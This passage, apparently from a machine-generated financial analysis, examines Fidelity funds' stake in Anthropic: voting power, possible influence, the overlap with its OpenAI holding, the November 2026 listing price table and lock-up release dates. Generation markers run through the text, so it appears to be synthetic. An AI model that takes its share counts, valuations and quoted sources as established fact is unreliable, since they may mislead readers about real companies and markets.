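That is too low, because a large part of Anthropic's stock doesn't vote. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares after the listing. At Fidelity's estimated mark of $82, a $5 billion stake is about 61 million shares, which is 0.8% of Class A and therefore about 0.4% of the general vote. If the $5 billion figure came from older fund reports that still used the Series H price of $58.90, the funds would own about 85 million shares and have 0.55% of the vote.

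Neither figure is large enough to affect a general vote, which the founders can win on their own. The funds' votes would count for more if Anthropic proposed a charter change that specifically harmed Class A shareholders, because Delaware law generally gives the affected class a separate vote. Even then, Fidelity would have only about 1% of that class's votes.

Anthropic also does not have to name Fidelity as a major shareholder, because Fidelity's holding is far too small. US rules require a prospectus to list anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting stock. For Class A, 5% is about 387 million shares, worth $32 billion at the listing price.

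Fidelity also does not appear to have special rights. The Trust and the general vote fill all seven board seats, so none is reserved for an investor. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 contracts and other documents filed with the prospectus. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and a general investors' rights agreement, but Rijo mentions none made with Fidelity alone. Investors' rights agreements usually help early investors register their shares for resale.

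### Influence without votes

Votes are a poor guide to influence at Anthropic. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, and that both hold non-voting Class N stock. So Fidelity's funds have more votes than either on general matters. But Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and their contracts set conditions for some of its financing. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

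Any informal influence Fidelity had would have to come from being a repeat buyer. It had invested in every round since March 2025 and co-led one of them, so Anthropic had a reason to keep it satisfied while it still needed private money. The only evidence is this pattern of purchases, which suggests that Fidelity had good access to the company, but not that Anthropic ever changed a decision at its request.

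Fidelity's share of Anthropic's funding also limits how much influence it could plausibly have. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. If Fidelity's funds paid about $1.1 billion for their shares, as the estimate from Contrafund's costs suggests, they supplied less than 1% of the money raised. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion more from the listing and the private share sale alongside it, so it now depends even less on any one fund manager.

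US mutual funds must publish each year how they voted at shareholder meetings, so the votes of Fidelity's funds at Anthropic's annual meetings will be public. The funds don't have to disclose what their managers say to a company in private.

### The OpenAI stake

According to Welch, Fidelity's funds also own about $1.1 billion of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. That is nearly a third of the estimated $3.5 billion of OpenAI that mutual fund firms hold. Fidelity's Anthropic stake is about 4.5 times as large, but much of its value comes from the rise in Anthropic's share price, so the gap doesn't show which company Fidelity's managers preferred.

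In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors that included Fidelity. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI had asked investors in the round not to fund five rival companies, including Anthropic, and that the request was not legally binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that OpenAI had not generally barred investors from backing rivals. He said that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made a "non-passive" investment in a competitor.

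Fidelity's purchases are consistent with both accounts. Its funds already owned Anthropic shares when OpenAI made the request, and they bought more about four months later, in February 2025, so they evidently did not consider themselves barred from investing in Anthropic. Whether Fidelity lost any access to OpenAI's information as a result is less clear. A mutual fund without a board seat would normally count as a passive investor, but co-leading a rival's funding round makes that easier to dispute.

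The main argument for owning both Anthropic and OpenAI is that nobody knows which will do better, and a fund's job is partly to spread that risk. Other large managers' funds also own both, including T. Rowe Price Blue Chip Growth and Capital Group's funds, which hold $1.7 billion of OpenAI and a larger stake in Anthropic.

Fidelity's stake in OpenAI, however, gives savers in its funds little protection if Anthropic loses ground to OpenAI. If Anthropic's shares fell by 20%, the funds would lose about $1 billion, and OpenAI's shares would have to rise by about 90% to offset the loss. Shares in both companies would also probably fall if investors lost confidence in AI.

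Critics of what economists call common ownership worry that an investor in two competitors may prefer that they compete less hard, because it gains less when one takes customers from the other. The concern is most serious in industries such as airlines, where a few fund managers have each held several per cent of all the large companies. Fidelity has about half a per cent of Anthropic's general vote, so it has no realistic way to make the company compete less aggressively.

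Confidential information is a more practical problem. An investor that examines the finances and plans of two private rivals could let what it learns about one affect its dealings with the other, even if it passes nothing on. The listing has reduced this risk for Anthropic, because a listed company must publish regular accounts and generally can't give important information to selected investors first. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

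### The listing

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and announced that it and some existing shareholders would sell 980 million shares, for a total of $81.3 billion. Stan calls it the largest initial public offering on record.

Larger figures for the amount raised include two further sales. The banks running the offering used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google and NVIDIA, also bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares at the same price. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds, including both sales, at about $119.5 billion before fees.

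The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. They opened above the offer price, at $111.50, but lost half of that gain by the close. *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of the listing, follows the price over the next two weeks.

| | Share price | Compared with $83 | Anthropic's market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering price | $83.00 | | $1.11 trillion |
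| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | +34% | $1.49 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | +17% | $1.30 trillion |
| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | +6% | $1.18 trillion |
| Close, 25 November | $82.79 | −0.3% | $1.11 trillion |
| Close, 2 December | $111.78 | +35% | $1.49 trillion |

The market values in the table are the share price multiplied by the 13.37 billion shares outstanding after the offering. That count includes the banks' extra shares and comes from the final prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

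News reports often gave $1.5 trillion at the offering price instead. That figure is based on about 18.1 billion shares, including those Anthropic may issue later, such as shares for employees' stock options and shares promised to Amazon in exchange for its loans. A lower figure of $1.03 trillion leaves out the banks' extra shares and 847 million shares that an Anthropic subsidiary holds for charitable giving. The $1.11 trillion figure follows the usual method for a listed company, while the $1.5 trillion figure better reflects how many shares may eventually divide future profits.

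Fidelity's last private valuation of $1.35 trillion was also based on more shares than the market value of $1.11 trillion, so the lower figure did not mean a loss for its funds.

### What the listing meant for the funds

The shares Fidelity's funds bought in the Series F were worth 5.9 times their cost at the offering price and 7.9 times at the close on 2 December. By then, Series E shares were worth about 20 times their cost, and shares from the Series H, which was six months old, had nearly doubled in value.

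If Fidelity's funds owned between 61 million and 85 million shares and sold none, their stake was worth $6.8 billion to $9.5 billion on 2 December. A week earlier, it had been worth $5.0 billion to $7.0 billion.

It is not yet clear whether the funds bought more shares in the offering. Fidelity was not among the seven buyers in the private sale, and Anthropic's announcements do not name the buyers in the public one. A large existing shareholder had a good chance of receiving shares. However, more than half of the about 1,200 institutions that placed orders received nothing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026).

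Lee reports that Fidelity was also one of several brokers through which individuals received about 20% of the offering. The shares sold through Fidelity belong to its brokerage customers, not to its mutual funds.

The funds' portfolio reports for the end of November should show whether they bought. Contrafund, for example, held 829,000 Anthropic shares in July, which became 8.29 million after the ten-for-one split. A higher number in the November report would mean it had bought more since July.

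### When the funds can sell

The Fidelity funds can immediately sell any shares they bought in the public offering, but their older shares are almost certainly subject to a lock-up. MarketWatch reports that lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares. That is more than the number of shares outstanding because it includes some that Anthropic has not yet issued, so few earlier investors can be exempt. The Fidelity funds that bought from FTX in 2024 had also accepted Anthropic's existing limits on resale.

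The lock-up ends in stages. The first release, on the opening day of trading, covered up to 315 million shares. Fidelity could not use it because it was only for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

Other holders can start selling their shares on 15 December, up to a limit of 303 million. Further releases follow on 5 January (303 million), 19 January (353 million) and 2 February (353 million). Another 1.7 billion shares are released shortly after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Lee reports that the last restrictions end in November 2027.

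Neither article gives the share of each release that belongs to outside investors such as Fidelity. If every holder can sell the same proportion, the four releases up to 2 February would free about 8% of the funds' older shares. Fidelity would then have to keep most of its stake until well into 2027, whatever the price.

MarketWatch argues that the releases could push the price down, because they will more than double the number of shares available to trade by early February. But the schedule was public before trading began, so buyers could already take it into account. The price rose 35% between 25 November and 2 December, with the first of these releases less than two weeks away.
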